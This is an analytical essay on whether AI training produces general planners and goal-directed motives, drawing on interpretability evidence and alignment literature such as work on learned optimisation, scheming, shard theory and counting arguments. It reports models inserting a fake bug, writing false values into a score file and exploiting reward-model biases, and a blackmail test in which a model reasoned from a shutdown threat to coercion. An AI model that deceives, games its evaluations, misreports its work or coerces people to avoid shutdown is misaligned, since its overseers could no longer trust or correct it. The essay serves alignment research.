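The lens showed similar signs when Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved in other tests. In one, the model failed to find a bug in code and decided to insert a fake one. "Panic" appeared as it changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception. In another, it edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Each example is a single transcript, and the words could reflect the model's recognition of what it was doing as easily as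 a motive for doing it.

The strongest causal evidence concerns a good motive. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on principles such as honesty when interrupted partway through a task. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an AI agent had inserted a fake bug and had to report on its progress. The average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. After the training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the J-space. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score.

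So a trained-in concern can enter the J-space and change behaviour from there, and a bad motive could presumably do the same. But the behaviour in this case was an honest or dishonest report, which needs little planning. The evidence from all these cases shows that motives are represented in the same medium as the model's reasoning and sometimes affect a choice. No experiment traces the steps of a long plan back to a motive that set its goal.

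The lens could also miss such a plan, since well-practised behaviour can bypass the J-space.

### Why training might build a general planner

There is little direct evidence, so expectations about larger models depend heavily on theory. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues describe learned optimisers, which are trained systems that search through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. They argue that training favours compact solutions, and that a search procedure is more compact than a memorised response to every situation.

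The Sokoban network supports part of this because it learned to search although nobody built search into it. But it has no explicit score for a finished plan, so it doesn't fully fit the description.

Wentworth goes further in *What's General-Purpose Search*, arguing that training should favour a search process that can accept a wide range of goals, mainly because solving a large problem involves solving smaller ones. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it helps to plan a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A process that can accept any start and end point can call itself on each part of the journey. The ability to accept new goals would therefore be useful for ordinary tasks, even if the system as a whole only ever had one goal.

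Wentworth also argues that many heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar benefits from looking for a free slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip or a holiday. If a planner's heuristics are like this, most of them would still work when its goal changed.

In the comments, Ivan Vendrov questions the argument from compactness. Vendrov says training tends to favour small weights, which is not the same as favouring short programs. If large models contained short programs and many spare parameters, it should have been possible to shrink GPT-3 tenfold or more, but at the time people could shrink such models only about twofold before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replies that small weights and short descriptions may be nearly equivalent, and that it would already be a lot if half of a model's parameters were spare.

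Vendrov accepts that general methods for producing heuristics make learned search more likely, but expects that being able to reuse a search on smaller problems will help mainly recurrent networks. The recurrent Sokoban network and the piecemeal planning in Qwen-3, a transformer, fit that expectation. But a transformer that writes out its reasoning can use its own text as input and repeat a procedure, so this limit on transformers may not apply to reasoning models.

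A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* objects that the best planners for any one task are specialised. The chess program Stockfish searches through moves, but it uses heuristics to judge who is winning. If its goal were instead to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics would be of little use, and it would have to recompute its stored endgame positions.

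Other participants reply that systems this specialised would not be the general ones that pose most of the risk. To illustrate generality, Wentworth describes a person whose job ranged from building a prototype office to shipping books abroad, often with no chance to practise. In another thread, a commenter points out that if a model generates ten plans and picks one, generating them may be most of the work, so changing the goal used to choose among them would achieve little. Wentworth answers that the same search would also produce many of the subgoals. The commenter accepts that a model could be built this way but still expects real ones to be more closely tuned to their training tasks.

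The best evidence for Wentworth's theory would be a single component that takes goals from unrelated tasks and produces suitable steps for each. Haiku's backward division accepts different goals but handles only one kind of problem. In Qwen-3, the circuits for articles and couplets share a template but not a mechanism, which is evidence against the theory in small models. However, those models plan in only a few situations, and Wentworth's argument applies most strongly to systems that face many different problems.

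### Clean goals, messy goals and no goal slot

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might behave well during training in order to gain power later, describes two ways a model could be directed at goals. In the clean version, the model has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that plans for whatever the slot contains. Changing the goal redirects the whole engine, as the risk argument assumes. In the messy version, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, so nothing in the model corresponds neatly to a goal.

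People fall somewhere between general planning and task-specific heuristics. They can plan for a task they have never done before, but they also grab a biscuit because they walked past the jar. Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning about goals, and pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations to favour heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts could fail in another market.

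If a model is messy, it won't automatically apply all its skills to a new motive. Carlsmith imagines an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities, and an equally able colleague who enjoys the work. The advocate will probably do the job worse, because compassion will interfere. Similarly, a model with a bad motive might need new habits and patterns of attention before it could pursue that motive well. Training on long tasks could supply some of these by getting the model used to thinking about distant consequences.

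The J-space swaps suggest that facts are arranged fairly cleanly, since circuits for several questions could use China in place of France. The evidence about motives looks messier. In the model that exploits reward models, chocolate recommendations came partly from the general strategy and partly from a separate habit. In Leela, a preference for safety was mixed up with playing strength, so reducing the preference's influence changed which puzzles the network could solve. But messiness doesn't guarantee safety, since, as Carlsmith points out, humans are messy in this sense and still seek power.

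Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory applies a similar idea to motives. It treats an agent's values as influences shaped by past rewards, each active only in some contexts. On this view, a tendency to prolong conversations might be strong in customer-service chats and absent when the model plans software. It would be evidence against the theory if a narrow motive were active everywhere and directed plans in unrelated tasks.

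The two models with trained-in bad behaviour give mixed evidence for shard theory. In the one that learned to cheat at programming, words about deception appeared on coding prompts but not on others, as shard theory predicts. In the one that exploits reward models, the bias features were active in every conversation. A defender of shard theory could reply that being the Assistant is itself a context, and that this motive mostly switches off outside it. That fits the evidence but is not very reassuring, because a chatbot does nearly all its work as the Assistant.

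Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the goal slot in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that keeping goals separate from planning is inefficient, because the model has to retain information useful only for goals it doesn't have and can't take full advantage of shortcuts that suit its actual task. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules, so they expect training to produce heuristics that each respond to particular contexts. In their view, a "goal" is just a convenient description of the resulting behaviour.

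Belrose and Pope add that even an explicit internal objective may do little to direct a system's behavior. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation and a classifier to pick the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The chosen plan depends on both the model's proposals and the classifier. If the model proposes a vast number of plans, Belrose and Pope expect the system to find flaws in the classifier, such as a low predicted risk for plans in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to discover that blackmailing the hospital would prevent lawsuits.

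Leela fits this account fairly well, since its preference for safety affects which move it chooses but does not make its look-ahead search for safety. The account applies less well to a model that can reason about its objective in words. In the blackmail test, the written reasoning sometimes went from the threat of shutdown to the conclusion that coercion was the only way to avoid it, although the emails had made the means of coercion obvious.

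As Carlsmith's discussion of unfamiliar tasks suggests, people are the obvious counterexample to the claim that general planning requires too many resources to arise. Very varied training could also make one flexible planner more efficient than many task-specific heuristics. The resource argument is therefore most convincing for narrow systems such as Leela and weakest for the general-purpose agents that the risk argument is about.

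The model that exploits reward models also makes it harder to treat goals as mere descriptions of behaviour. It exploited biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting, and suppressing one group of features reduced several of these behaviours at once. A representation of what reward models rate highly therefore helps to cause the behaviour as well as describe it. Belrose and Pope could reply that the training documents described the biases, so the model was still reproducing patterns in its data. That reply is weaker for biases the model first encountered in a prompt, because it had to apply its strategy to something new. But the prompt stated what the reward model rated highly, so the model did not have to work this out itself.
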